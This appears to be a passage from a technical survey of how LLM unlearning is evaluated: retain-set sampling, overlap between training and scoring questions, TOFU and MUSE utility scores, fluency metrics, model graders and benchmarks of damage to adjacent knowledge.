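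Peleg and colleagues compared training on this full set with training on a narrower one that had only direct forget questions and retain questions on related subjects. With the full set, the score on held-out retain questions rose from 23.8 to 45.2 per cent for gradient ascent with a retain term, against 51.1 for the original model. For NPO, the score fell by a point, to 39.8, but the share of target facts the model still revealed, in the worst case over all question forms, dropped from 96 to 12 per cent. The full set also contained more kinds of forget question, so these gains can't all be attributed to the retain examples.

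*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) concludes that a diverse mix of neighbours balances forgetting and retention better than any single set. The number of distinct examples may matter less. *RA$^2$* (2026) cut a WikiText retain set from 500 examples to 25 and repeated the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same. MMLU accuracy was 56.6 per cent with 500 examples, 52.9 with 250 (the lowest value) and 56.0 with 25, so MMLU alone gives little reason to prefer 500 examples to 25. Two scores for adjacent knowledge changed more, with one rising from 41.8 to 51.8 and the other falling from 56.3 to 48.4.

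### Sampling nearby examples more often

If damage falls mostly on close neighbours, training can focus more on them. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *What Should LLMs Forget*. They used reinforcement learning for unlearning, which rewards the model based on the answers it writes. On forget questions, the reward favours refusals and penalises the forgotten facts, and on retain questions it does the opposite.

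They first checked that damage is local. For each retain example, they measured its distance from the forget set and how far the model's answer had moved from the original model's answer, again by ROUGE-L. Closer examples changed more. The distance uses the model's internal activations:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h_x-\mu_f)^\top\, \Sigma_f^{-1}\, (h_x-\mu_f)}$$

Here h_x is the activation vector for example x, and μ_f and Σ_f are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the forget set. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for less in directions where the forget examples vary widely.

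The procedure then ranks all retain examples from nearest to farthest and gives each a sampling weight:

$$w(x) = 1 + \beta \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\mathrm{rank}(x)}{\lceil \alpha\, |D_r| \rceil}\right)$$

α is the fraction of the retain set that counts as the neighbourhood, |D_r| is the number of retain examples, and β sets the size of the boost. With α at 10 per cent and β at 3, the nearest example has a weight of almost 4, an example halfway through the neighbourhood has 2.5, and everything outside has 1. The nearest tenth of the retain set then supplies about 22 per cent of the draws. Xu and colleagues compute the ranking once, before the reinforcement learning starts. In a check on part of their data, the order barely changed during training.

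Their main experiment used RWKU and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They started from an existing method, *RULE* (2025), and added their three changes one at a time, under two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The retain score averages ROUGE-L recall on fill-in-the-blank and ordinary questions about neighbouring knowledge. A lower forget score is better.

| Version | Forget, PPO | Retain, PPO | Forget, GRPO | Retain, GRPO |
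|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| RULE | 30.3 | 61.4 | 32.5 | 71.9 |
| + rewards for single tokens | 27.7 | 63.9 | 25.6 | 70.4 |
| + flatter predictions for forgotten facts | 24.0 | 61.6 | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| + more sampling of neighbours | 23.7 | 67.7 | 22.6 | 71.1 |

The new sampling rule raised the retain score by about six points under both algorithms and hardly changed forgetting. It recovered roughly a quarter of what the model had lost by that stage. Under GRPO, most of the gain only offset the loss from the previous step, and the finished method retained slightly less than RULE.

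This is the only model on which Xu and colleagues tested the sampling rule separately. They also ran the full method on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, where it produced more forgetting than RULE but a lower retain score in all four comparisons. On Llama-3-8B, MMLU did not detect the local damage. The original model scored 63.3 and the two finished versions scored 63.5 and 63.0, although the finished versions' scores on neighbouring knowledge had dropped by 16 to 20 points.

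### Scoring questions the model has trained on

If the same retain questions serve for both training and scoring, the score can't separate general protection from practice on those particular questions. An optimiser can lower the loss on a question by storing its answer, which does nothing for the next question on the same subject. (TruthfulQA scores, for example, can rise when that test serves as the retain set.)

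To measure how large the difference can be, Peleg and colleagues unlearned the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using the narrower training set. They then scored each model on the retain questions used in its training and on new questions equally far in subject from the disaster. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Trained questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
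| Original model | 27.7 | 36.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 76.5 | 20.8 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 |
| JensUn | 26.9 | 36.0 |

NPO seems to have nearly tripled the model's knowledge when measured on the trained questions, but the model's score fell by 15 points on the new ones. Gradient ascent shows the same pattern, with a smaller gain and a bigger loss. The two groups of questions aren't equally hard, so each score has to be compared with the original model's score in the same column.

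The results split by type of retain term. NPO and gradient ascent used a loss that rewards the correct answer, so they taught the model facts it hadn't known. RMU and JensUn, a method that matches probability distributions, train the model to preserve its earlier behavior on the retain examples, including its mistakes, and their scores barely moved in either column. A retention score well above the original model's is therefore a warning that the model may have trained on the test. These figures come from one topic and one small model, but the gap for NPO is too wide to dismiss.

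SUITE's own design separates training questions from scoring questions. Half the questions in the eleven nearest tiers are used for training and the other half for scoring, while the five farthest tiers are used only for scoring. An evaluator can then test whether protection extends to subjects absent from training.

In TOFU, Maini and colleagues draw retain examples for unlearning from the same set they later use for scoring. The overlap depends on the size of the task, because they use at most one retain example for each forget example and run five passes. Forgetting 1 per cent of the authors allows 200 draws from 3,960 questions, so training uses at most 5 per cent of the retain set. Forgetting 10 per cent allows 2,000 draws from 3,600, or up to 56 per cent. Researchers who train for longer can cover the whole set. A cleaner version would reserve some of the retained authors for scoring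 and keep them out of the unlearning loss. The unlearned model would still have seen those authors in its initial training on all 200, but so would the model before unlearning.

This problem may affect the neighbourhood sampling result, because Xu and colleagues never state that they kept the neighbour questions they scored separate from the retain examples they sampled. If the two overlap, sampling neighbours more often trains the model more on the test questions, and that alone could explain the six-point gain. They took several settings from RULE, which is claimed to generalise to unseen test cases, so they may well have kept the two sets separate. The final retain scores also stayed far below the original model's, which suggests the model did not memorise heavily. This is weak evidence, though, because training with rewards may affect memorisation differently from training with a prediction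 loss.

To test the sampling rule directly, an experimenter would divide the people and subjects near the forget set between training and scoring before computing any distances. They would then train one model with uniform sampling and another with the new sampling weights, and compare the two only on the people and subjects reserved for scoring. Until someone runs this test, the benefit of the sampling rule is provisional, and the paper's claim that damage is local is better supported.

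### TOFU's model utility

TOFU reduces retention to a single number called model utility, which combines nine scores between 0 and 1, one for each of three measures on each of the three groups of questions.

**Probability.** For retained authors, this is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer a after the question q, adjusted for the answer's length |a| in tokens:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

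Each question about real authors or world facts comes with a list of possible answers, and this component of the score is the probability of the correct answer divided by the total probability of all the listed answers.

**ROUGE-L recall.** This score is the share of the reference answer's words that the model's written answer matches in order. One of TOFU's reference answers is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that ended the same sentence with "Romance" instead would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8, while a model that correctly replied "Historical Fiction" would score 0.2. A model that knows nothing about the subject can also score well above zero, as Llama-2-7B did when it scored 0.36 on questions about the invented authors before it had seen any of them.

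**Truth ratio.** GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase ã of each correct answer and five false answers in a similar format. The ratio compares their length-adjusted probabilities:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The component is max(0, 1 − R), which is high when the model assigns a much higher probability to the true answer than to the false ones. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase of the true answer because training on the original wording may have inflated its probability.

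Software implementations differ in how they compute the numerator of this fraction. *Replay What Matters* (2026) uses a geometric mean, while Maini and colleagues use an arithmetic mean. Suppose the five false answers have adjusted probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the true paraphrase has 0.2. The arithmetic mean gives R = 0.8 and a component of 0.20, while the geometric mean gives R = 0.66 and a component of 0.34.

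Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine components s₁ to s₉:

$$\mathrm{MU} = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/s_i}$$

Maini and colleagues defined model utility as the harmonic mean of nine scores so that one very low score would pull down the total. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.1, model utility is 9/(8/0.8 + 1/0.1) = 9/20 = 0.45. An ordinary average would be 0.72, which looks like a mild loss.

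This protection works between components but not within them. Suppose every component starts at 0.8, and unlearning reduces all three scores to zero for five of the 180 retained authors, who account for 100 of the 3,600 questions, or 2.8 per cent. Each of the three retained-author components is a plain average over questions, so it falls only to 0.8 × 175/180 = 0.778. Model utility falls from 0.80 to 0.79, which looks like noise even though the model has completely lost five authors. An easy remedy is to average each author's 20 questions separately and report the lowest of the 180 averages along with the total.

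The harmonic mean's second weakness is that it also rewards gains in the weakest component. *TULIP* (2026) cites an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B with a model utility of 0.690, up from 0.627 before unlearning. It attributes the increase to the probability terms, which can raise the total while the written answers stay the same or get worse. For example, if eight components are 0.8 and one probability component is 0.4, model utility is 0.72. If unlearning then raises the weak component to 0.6 and lowers all three ROUGE components to 0.7, model utility rises to 0.74, even though the written answers have become worse on every group of questions.

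*TULIP* argues that such a rise can't reflect retained knowledge because unlearning only removes information. That claim is too strong for methods that train on correct retain answers, as the NPO result on SUITE shows. *TULIP* drops six of the nine components and averages the three ROUGE scores. This removes the artefact, but Maini and colleagues included probability because an answer can become much less probable and still be the model's first choice, without changing the ROUGE score. Publishing all nine components next to the total avoids having to choose between the full score and the ROUGE average.

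### MUSE's utility score

MUSE measures utility more simply than TOFU. The model answers questions about the retain text, and its utility is the mean ROUGE score of its answers. This score is easier to interpret than TOFU's because it doesn't involve probabilities or combine different kinds of quantities. It also covers less, because every question comes from the retain text and MUSE has no counterpart to TOFU's real authors and world facts. Methods with a retain term also train on that text. MUSE does have a holdout set of text that the model has never seen, but uses it to test for privacy leaks and leaves it out of the utility score.

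Unlike SUITE, MUSE compares each score with that of a retrained reference model. On the news articles, the original model scored 55.2 and the reference 55.0, so the choice of baseline makes little difference. On the Harry Potter task, the original scored 66.9 and the reference 74.5. One method, which subtracts a set of weight changes from the model, scored 64.7. Lee and colleagues list this as a 13 per cent loss relative to the reference, but it is only 2.2 points below the original model's score, which would itself count as a 10 per cent loss by the same calculation.

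The utility score also determines when unlearning stops. For gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, Lee and colleagues stop after the first pass that leaves utility below the reference's, or after ten passes if that never happens. On the news task, utility starts only 0.2 points above the reference's. On the Harry Potter task, it starts below the reference's 74.5, so a run ends after one pass unless that pass raises utility above 74.5.

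The rule therefore limits damage only if the damage builds up slowly. Plain gradient ascent ended the news task with a utility of zero, so under this rule its utility must have fallen from at least 55.0 to zero within one pass. A usable model may have existed partway through, and checking the score every few updates would have shown whether one did. But those checks would turn the retain questions into a tuning set, so the evaluator would need new questions for the final score.

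## Measuring fluency and free-form answers

The ROUGE scores in TOFU and MUSE count matching words, so they are a poor measure of whether a whole answer is readable. A fluency score measures how well-formed a model's text is, whether or not it is true. Researchers compute one from the probabilities a model gives to the text (perplexity) or from how often phrases repeat (n-gram entropy), or they score the text with a gibberish classifier or another language model.

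### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and some papers report the loss instead. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

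An evaluator can run the original and unlearned models on ordinary human text and compare their losses. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) does this with WikiText and reports the loss alongside MMLU. The retain examples used in training come from a different corpus, so WikiText is a fairly independent check. WikiText would be a weak check on RMU as Li and colleagues ran it, because their retain term trains on it.

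The average can hide narrow damage, as it does in MMLU. If 1 per cent of the tokens concern a damaged subject and the loss on them rises by 2, the average loss rises by 0.02 and perplexity by only 2 per cent. The test is also easier than writing an answer, because the model predicts each token from correct human text. When it writes an answer, it has to continue from its own words, and an early mistake can spoil the rest.

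*Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) instead measures the perplexity of the unlearned model's output under a separate reference model. This tests text the model itself wrote, but lower perplexity counts as better, so repetitive text can score very well. Once a phrase has repeated a few times, the reference model can predict the next word almost with certainty. Suppose that in a 100-token output the first two tokens have a probability of 0.001 each and the other 98, all repeats, have 0.95 each. The perplexity is 1.2, far lower than for ordinary prose.

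### N-gram entropy

RWKU's fluency score does penalise repetition. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, give the model general instructions from AlpacaEval and look at the n-grams in its answers, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The score is a weighted average of the entropies for n = 2 and n = 3. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) gives the formula for each entropy:

$$H_n = -\sum_k f(k)\log_2 f(k)$$

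Here f(k) is the share of the text's n-grams equal to k. A repetitive text has few distinct n-grams, each with a large share, so its entropy is low.

Suppose someone asks three models who first climbed Mount Everest. This table counts each word as a token, ignores punctuation and capitals, and gives word pairs a weight of one third and word triples a weight of two thirds.

| Invented output | H₂ | H₃ | Weighted |
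|---|---|---|---|
| The mountain the mountain the mountain the mountain the mountain the mountain | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mount Everest stands in Peru, where Napoleon first climbed it in 1720. | 3.46 | 3.32 | 3.37 |
| Hillary and Tenzing Norgay. | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

The first output contains only two different pairs, one six times and the other five, so its entropy is about 1 bit. In the second, all 11 pairs and all 10 triples are different, so their entropies are log₂ 11 and log₂ 10, the highest possible for 12 words. Any other 12 words without a repeated pair would also score 3.37, including a true sentence or the same words in a random order. The correct answer scores barely more than the repetitive one because it is short.

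The same pattern appears in real results. Jin and colleagues unlearned one celebrity at a time from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and averaged the results across 100 celebrities. Factuality is the score on TriviaQA.

| Version | Fluency | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 705.8 | 53.5 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 725.9 | 25.8 |
| NPO | 712.2 | 41.2 |
| Representation engineering | 703.7 | 17.9 |
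| Refusal training | 588.1 | 59.3 |

Direct preference optimisation had the highest fluency score, but the model lost half of its factuality. In this experiment the method rewarded the model for writing invented descriptions of the celebrity, and Jin and colleagues conclude that this encouraged it to make things up. Representation engineering, which shifts the activations while the model runs, reduced the model's factuality by two thirds and its score on a reasoning test by more than a third, but reduced its fluency by only 0.3 per cent.

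Refusal training has the worst fluency and the best factuality. Jin and colleagues suggest that teaching the model to say it doesn't know may have harmed its ability to write, but shorter answers could also explain the low fluency. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) links its own trade-offs between fluency and factuality to shorter or more cautious answers. Shorter answers would also raise factuality, because TriviaQA's word-overlap score penalises surplus words, and refusal training is unlikely to have taught the model new facts. The fluency scores seem to be bits multiplied by 100, since the 2026 study reports values around 6.9 on the same benchmark. If so, 705.8 corresponds to about 133 equally common n-grams and 588.1 to about 59.

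Papers still use the measure, and *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) fairly calls it a "fluency proxy". Its scale varies, however. *Erasing Without Remembering* gives the same definition and reports averages of 0.40 and 0.55. Only scores from the same run, with the same limit on answer length, are safe to compare.

### Gibberish classifiers

A classifier can recognise some broken text that entropy misses, such as words in a random order. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) provides shared software for running TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and includes a score called Forget Fluency. The unlearned model answers questions related to the forget set, and a classifier estimates whether each answer is gibberish. *OpenUnlearning* then divides this score and TOFU's model utility each by its value before unlearning, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results.

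The combined score does not show whether model utility or fluency fell. On TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, RMU had a combined utility of 0.61. That could mean intact model utility with fluency at 44 per cent of its original value, or intact fluency with model utility at 44 per cent, and a developer would respond differently to each. The retrained reference scored 0.99. If neither component exceeds 1, its fluency must have been at least 97 per cent of the original model's. A model that never saw the forgotten authors can therefore still write well-formed answers about them, so lack of knowledge alone does not explain gibberish.

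*Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) uses a classifier that labels text as noise, word salad, mild gibberish or clean, and cites an accuracy of 97.36 per cent for it. Even a small error rate matters when broken answers are rare. If 10 of 1,000 answers are gibberish and the classifier is wrong 2.64 per cent of the time on good and bad text alike, it will flag about 26 good answers and about 10 bad ones. Running the classifier on the original model's answers to the same prompts gives an estimate of these false alarms. The classifier may also make more errors on the output of damaged models than on the text used to measure its accuracy.

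Like entropy, a gibberish classifier doesn't measure factual accuracy. It would probably label the sentence about Napoleon in Peru as clean, and also a refusal to answer a harmless question.

### Separate scores for separate prompts

Many unlearning methods change a model's behavior mainly when the forgotten subject comes up. A model can write a good cover letter and then produce a string of fragments when someone asks about a virus. RWKU's fluency score can't detect this, because the AlpacaEval instructions are unrelated to the celebrity the model was meant to forget. Forget Fluency covers the forgotten subject but not the ordinary requests that make up most of a model's use.

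Mixing the prompts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a test has 800 prompts on unrelated subjects, 100 on adjacent subjects and 100 from the forget set, and the model writes readable answers to 99, 70 and 5 per cent of them, respectively. The model is almost unharmed on unrelated subjects, noticeably worse on adjacent ones and unusable on the forgotten one, but the overall rate of 86.7 per cent suggests a mild general decline.

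Some studies already use more than one kind of prompt. *Erasing Without Remembering* scores fluency on forget questions and rephrased versions of them, among other sets, and gives an example where gradient ascent left the model repeating itself. *CRISP* (2025) uses 100 prompts about general concepts in biology and computing, such as genetics and encryption, and about concepts closer to the target, such as infection and malware. People also use all four words in harmless questions, so broken text in the answers would affect ordinary users.

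The unlearned model should write as well as the original on unrelated and adjacent prompts, and as well as a retrained reference on forget-set prompts. The reference would admit ignorance or guess in normal sentences, though a developer removing a dangerous capability may prefer a clear refusal. Nonsense is neither a normal answer nor a clear refusal, and Fan and colleagues warn that the damage causing it may also affect answers to prompts outside the forget set.

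### The same models under multiple-choice and written tests

Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored forgetting on the same WMDP biology questions by multiple-choice accuracy and by an entailment score, which measures whether the model's written answer is factually consistent with the original model's correct answer. For retention, they compared three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA) with two that require written answers (GSM8K and IFEval).

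Methods that train the model to refuse looked much weaker than the others on multiple choice, probably because a model trained to write "I don't know" may still give the right letter the highest probability. Their results on written answers varied widely, and direct preference optimisation did best among them.

NPO scored similarly to RMU on multiple-choice tests of retention but much worse on written ones. TAR, a variant of RMU meant to make the forgotten knowledge harder to restore, also did much worse than RMU on the written tests.

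The disagreement is clearest on Qwen2.5-14B, which scored zero on GSM8K after NPO. If we average the published scores within each format, NPO is 3 points behind RMU on the multiple-choice tests and 60.5 points behind on the written ones. Subject matter could explain part of this difference, since IFEval tests something quite different from MMLU. But the gap between NPO and RMU is also far wider on GSM8K than on MathQA, and both test mathematics.

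Which Qwen model appears to have forgotten more also depends on the format. RMU had slightly lower multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP, while NPO had the lower entailment score, 0.28 against 0.34. Nonsense also gets a low entailment score because it isn't consistent with any correct answer, so part of NPO's advantage may come from its broken writing. Fan and colleagues similarly suggest that NPO and related methods resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to extract forgotten knowledge) because a model that writes badly can't reveal much. Forgetting scores on written answers therefore need to be accompanied by a fluency score for the same answers.

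A written test can still miss large differences in behavior. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* trained 3-billion-parameter models to unlearn with four different reward rules. All four lowered the overlap between the models' answers and the forgotten facts on RWKU. But on separate held-out questions, the models ranged from answering broadly with little leakage to refusing almost everything, a difference that RWKU's scores did not show.

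### Grading by another model

A grader that reads the whole answer can tell these behaviors apart. The best-known test of this kind is MT-Bench, which Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. A strong model such as GPT-4 rates every answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average rating. MT-Bench showed the collapse of the SCRUB version of Zephyr, whose MMLU score was still well above chance, but the MT-Bench questions are general and there are few of them. If 4 of the 160 answers fell from 8 to 1, the average would drop by less than 0.2.

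Graders can also recognise the same fact in different words. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) removed 10 per cent of the TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-1B and found cases where TOFU's probability, ROUGE and truth-ratio scores were near zero even though the answers still contained the forgotten information, rephrased. On retain questions, the same weakness can make a correct answer in new words look like lost knowledge. The paper recommends model graders partly because earlier research found that they agree better with people. But that research studied ordinary chat models, and a grader may be less reliable on the odd text that a damaged model produces.

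Zheng and colleagues found that model graders can favour longer answers and may favour answers in their own style. Graders can also mark a confident falsehood about an obscure subject as correct, so a test of factual retention should give them a reference answer. In *CRISP*, Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the prompts and graded the answers for fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, so any weakness in its judgement could affect both steps.

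The grader's instructions matter as well. *RULE* asks a grader to rate readability, helpfulness and truthfulness from 1 to 5. According to the prompt, the model is not allowed to answer questions about Stephen King, and the example of perfect readability is a sentence that correctly names his first novel. This is reasonable for readability, because a leak can be well written. But averaging the three ratings could reward a model for revealing what it was supposed to forget. Mentioning the unlearning in the prompt might also make the grader more lenient towards refusals, so it is safer to leave it out when grading readability.

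To check a grader, the evaluator can draw answers at random from every method and prompt group, hide which model wrote them, and have at least two people rate them with the same instructions. Agreement between the people shows how well any grader could be expected to do. Raw agreement is misleading when most answers are fine, so Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

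p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the chance agreement. Suppose that people call 20 of 200 answers broken, the grader also calls 20 broken, and only 8 are the same answers. They agree on 88 per cent of the sample, but chance alone would give 82 per cent, so κ is only 0.33. The grader has missed 12 of the 20 broken answers. This check should be repeated for each method, because a grader that is too kind to refusals would favour exactly those methods that produce them. Fan and colleagues name the lack of human ratings as a limitation of their own study.

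### What to report

An evaluator should publish separate results for three groups of prompts, because both the comparison and the warning signs differ.

| Prompts | Compare with | Signs of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Original model | Broken text, wrong answers, lost instructions |
| Adjacent | Original model | The same, and refusals of harmless questions |
| Forget set | Retrained reference, or the original for readability only | Broken text (count leaks and refusals separately) |

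The most useful figures for each group are the average answer length and the shares of answers that are empty, repetitive, nonsensical or refusals. Unrelated and adjacent prompts also need a correctness score. Researchers who report perplexity should name the text and the model that assigned the probabilities. Those who report entropy should give the n-gram weights, the scale and the limit on answer length, and those who use a classifier or grader should give its version, instructions and agreement with human ratings. Printing a few randomly chosen answers from each group in full lets readers see what the scores describe.

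## Testing knowledge adjacent to the forgotten subject

Adjacent knowledge is benign knowledge close in subject or wording to the forget set. Before testing it, an evaluator has to decide which nearby facts the model should still know. Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after launch. The model should no longer be able to explain the accident, but it should still know when Julius Caesar died. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher on the crew, is a harder case because most texts about her also discuss the accident. If the unlearned model no longer knows her profession, that could be damage or correct forgetting, depending on where the developer set the forget-retain boundary, which separates what the model should forget from what it should keep.

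### Which nearby facts should survive

One standard is that the unlearned model should keep whatever a model retrained without the documents on the forgotten subject would know. If the developer deleted every document about the Challenger accident and trained again, the new model would probably know less about Christa McAuliffe and about the rubber seals in rocket boosters, because those documents also covered them. Under this standard, the unlearned model is allowed to lose at most that much knowledge of either topic.

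SUITE, the test by Peleg and colleagues, instead defines each topic by a written list of 25 facts that the model should forget. The model should keep every fact that isn't on the list, including McAuliffe's profession if it isn't listed.

For hazardous subjects, developers usually rely on a judgement about dual use, meaning knowledge that serves both harmless and harmful purposes. Li and colleagues made such a judgement in WMDP when they separated expert-level virology from introductory virology.

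One objection to testing adjacent knowledge is that unlearning should remove some of it. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) partly accept this objection in *RippleBench*. They cite an argument by Fazl Barez and colleagues that a model can rebuild a removed capability from fragments of harmless knowledge, so a thorough removal would have to take some of those fragments too. They also describe a kind of unnecessary loss, in which a method suppresses two unrelated concepts only because the training text often mentions them together.

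Comparison with a reference model retrained without the forgotten material separates correct forgetting from damage. If the original model gets 80 per cent of the adjacent questions right, the reference 72 and the unlearned model 60, then 8 points of the loss are correct forgetting and 12 are damage. In practice this works only for material learned in a short extra training run, such as TOFU's profiles of fictitious authors.

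When the facts to be forgotten are written in a list, any loss outside the list counts as damage. This is fair only if the listed facts can't be worked out from the facts the model should keep. The space shuttle Challenger launched for the last time on the day of the disaster, so if the date of the disaster is on the list, the date of the last launch must be too. A list suits requests about a particular event or person, where someone can check for such overlaps by hand.

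Judging whether knowledge is dual-use answers the objection only where experts agree. For subjects they dispute, the evaluator can group the questions separately, publish the loss on them and leave it out of the damage score. Rinberg and colleagues say the loss should be large close to the target and small far from it, but leave open how it should fall in between.

### From neighbour questions to a scale of distance

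RWKU (Jin et al., 2024) was an early benchmark with a separate score for adjacent knowledge. Besides questions about each celebrity, it has neighbour questions about closely related facts that the model should keep. For a novelist, one might be about the cast of a film based on one of the novels. These questions can reveal damage that MMLU misses, as they did in Xu and colleagues' experiments. But RWKU doesn't control how far each neighbour lies from the target, as Peleg and colleagues point out, so its average can't show whether the damage extended beyond the celebrity's close associates.

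In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured damage in three layers of text at increasing distance from the forgotten passages. They divided WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into passages and used a small embedding model to turn each passage into 384 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then used a clustering program to sort the passages into ten subjects and discarded those that fitted none. They drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each subject and ran unlearning separately on each of the 100 sets. The nearest layer is the forget set itself, the middle layer is other passages on the same subject, and the far layer is passages from the other nine subjects.

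The experiments covered two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and three unlearning methods, gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own earlier predictions with the forgotten tokens made less likely. The main measure is the perplexity of a passage after unlearning divided by its perplexity before, so a ratio of 1 means no change. In all six combinations of model and method, the average ratio was highest on the forget set, lower on other passages on the same subject and lowest on other subjects.

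Gradient ascent multiplied Llama's perplexity by 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on adjacent knowledge and 2.42 on other subjects. On a logarithmic scale, the increase on other subjects was more than half the increase on the forget set. On Qwen, gradient ascent multiplied perplexity on the forget set by 12.85. NPO and UNDIAL raised it by 5 to 65 per cent across the two models. They also did less damage elsewhere, possibly because they removed less.

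Higher perplexity does not necessarily mean a model has lost facts, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and tested the Llama models on them after gradient ascent.

| Layer | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

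The order is the same, but the accuracy gap between the same subject and other subjects has almost disappeared. Accuracy differs clearly only between the forget set and everything else. Su and colleagues tested only this combination, and plain gradient ascent has no retain term to limit the damage.

The averages also hide differences between subjects. For NPO and UNDIAL on Llama, Su and colleagues measured how removing each subject affected every subject they tested. Some forget sets damaged a wider range of subjects than others, and some subjects were more easily damaged, whatever the model was forgetting.

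### Predicting the damage before unlearning

Because the damage depends on the forget set, a developer would like to know which forget sets are risky before training. Su and colleagues tried to predict this quantity:

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}$$

PPL is perplexity, f is the forget set, and e is a set of passages whose damage the developer wants to predict. A value of 0 means that e was not damaged, 1 means that it was damaged as much as the forget set, and above 1 means that it was damaged more.

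The predictors were ridge regression and two decision-tree methods, which used 80 features of the texts, such as length, variety of words and the distance between the average embeddings of f and e. Su and colleagues trained them on eight subjects and tested them on a ninth, rotating through all nine, and then tested them on a tenth subject they had set aside. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ρ that a predictor explains. Each row uses the predictor that did best in the rotation, since a developer would have to choose one before seeing the new subject.

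| Model and method | R² in the rotation | R² on the tenth subject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

On a new subject, the predictors explained about half of the variation in damage for gradient ascent and NPO, and more than 80 per cent for UNDIAL. The most informative feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the tested passages and the forget set, and damage was lower at greater distances. Features that compared the tested passages with the forget set mattered more than features of the passages alone.

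Su and colleagues recommend using the predictor to rank candidates, so that a developer can check the riskiest first. How well it ranks them is uncertain, because they report two incompatible sets of rank correlations for the rotation test. One set gives 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL, while the other, for Llama alone, gives 0.54 and 0.59. The predictor was also trained on 90 finished unlearning runs that used the same model and method. That much preparation makes sense for a company that handles many deletion requests, but not for a single request.

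### Distance from WMDP's biology questions

RippleBench measures distance in much finer steps and applies it to hazardous biology. Rinberg and colleagues started from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP and had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, name the topic of each, which gave 584 topics. A search program ranked Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each topic and returned the closest thousand. Claude then extracted facts from every article and wrote five four-option questions about them. The finished test has 352,961 different questions. Its result is a curve:

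$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[\,U(\theta,c') - U(\theta',c')\,\big]$$

Here c is the forgotten topic, c′ is a topic at distance x from it, U is accuracy on questions about c′, and θ and θ′ are the models before and after unlearning.

To check the ranking, Rinberg and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two topics was closer to a third. When one topic was among the ten nearest and the other was distant, the workers' answers matched the ranking 85 to 97 per cent of the time. When both were distant, agreement fell to chance. The ranks are therefore meaningful only as broad bands of distance. For influenza B, the ten nearest articles include influenza A, ranks 50 to 100 include enteroviruses, ranks 250 to 500 include herd immunity, and articles beyond rank 500 are unrelated to viruses. The same rank can mean different things for different topics, since the article at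 rank 50 may already be off the subject when Wikipedia has few articles on it. Words with two meanings also cause errors, such as a music album being ranked as the nearest neighbour of the herbicide Agent Orange.

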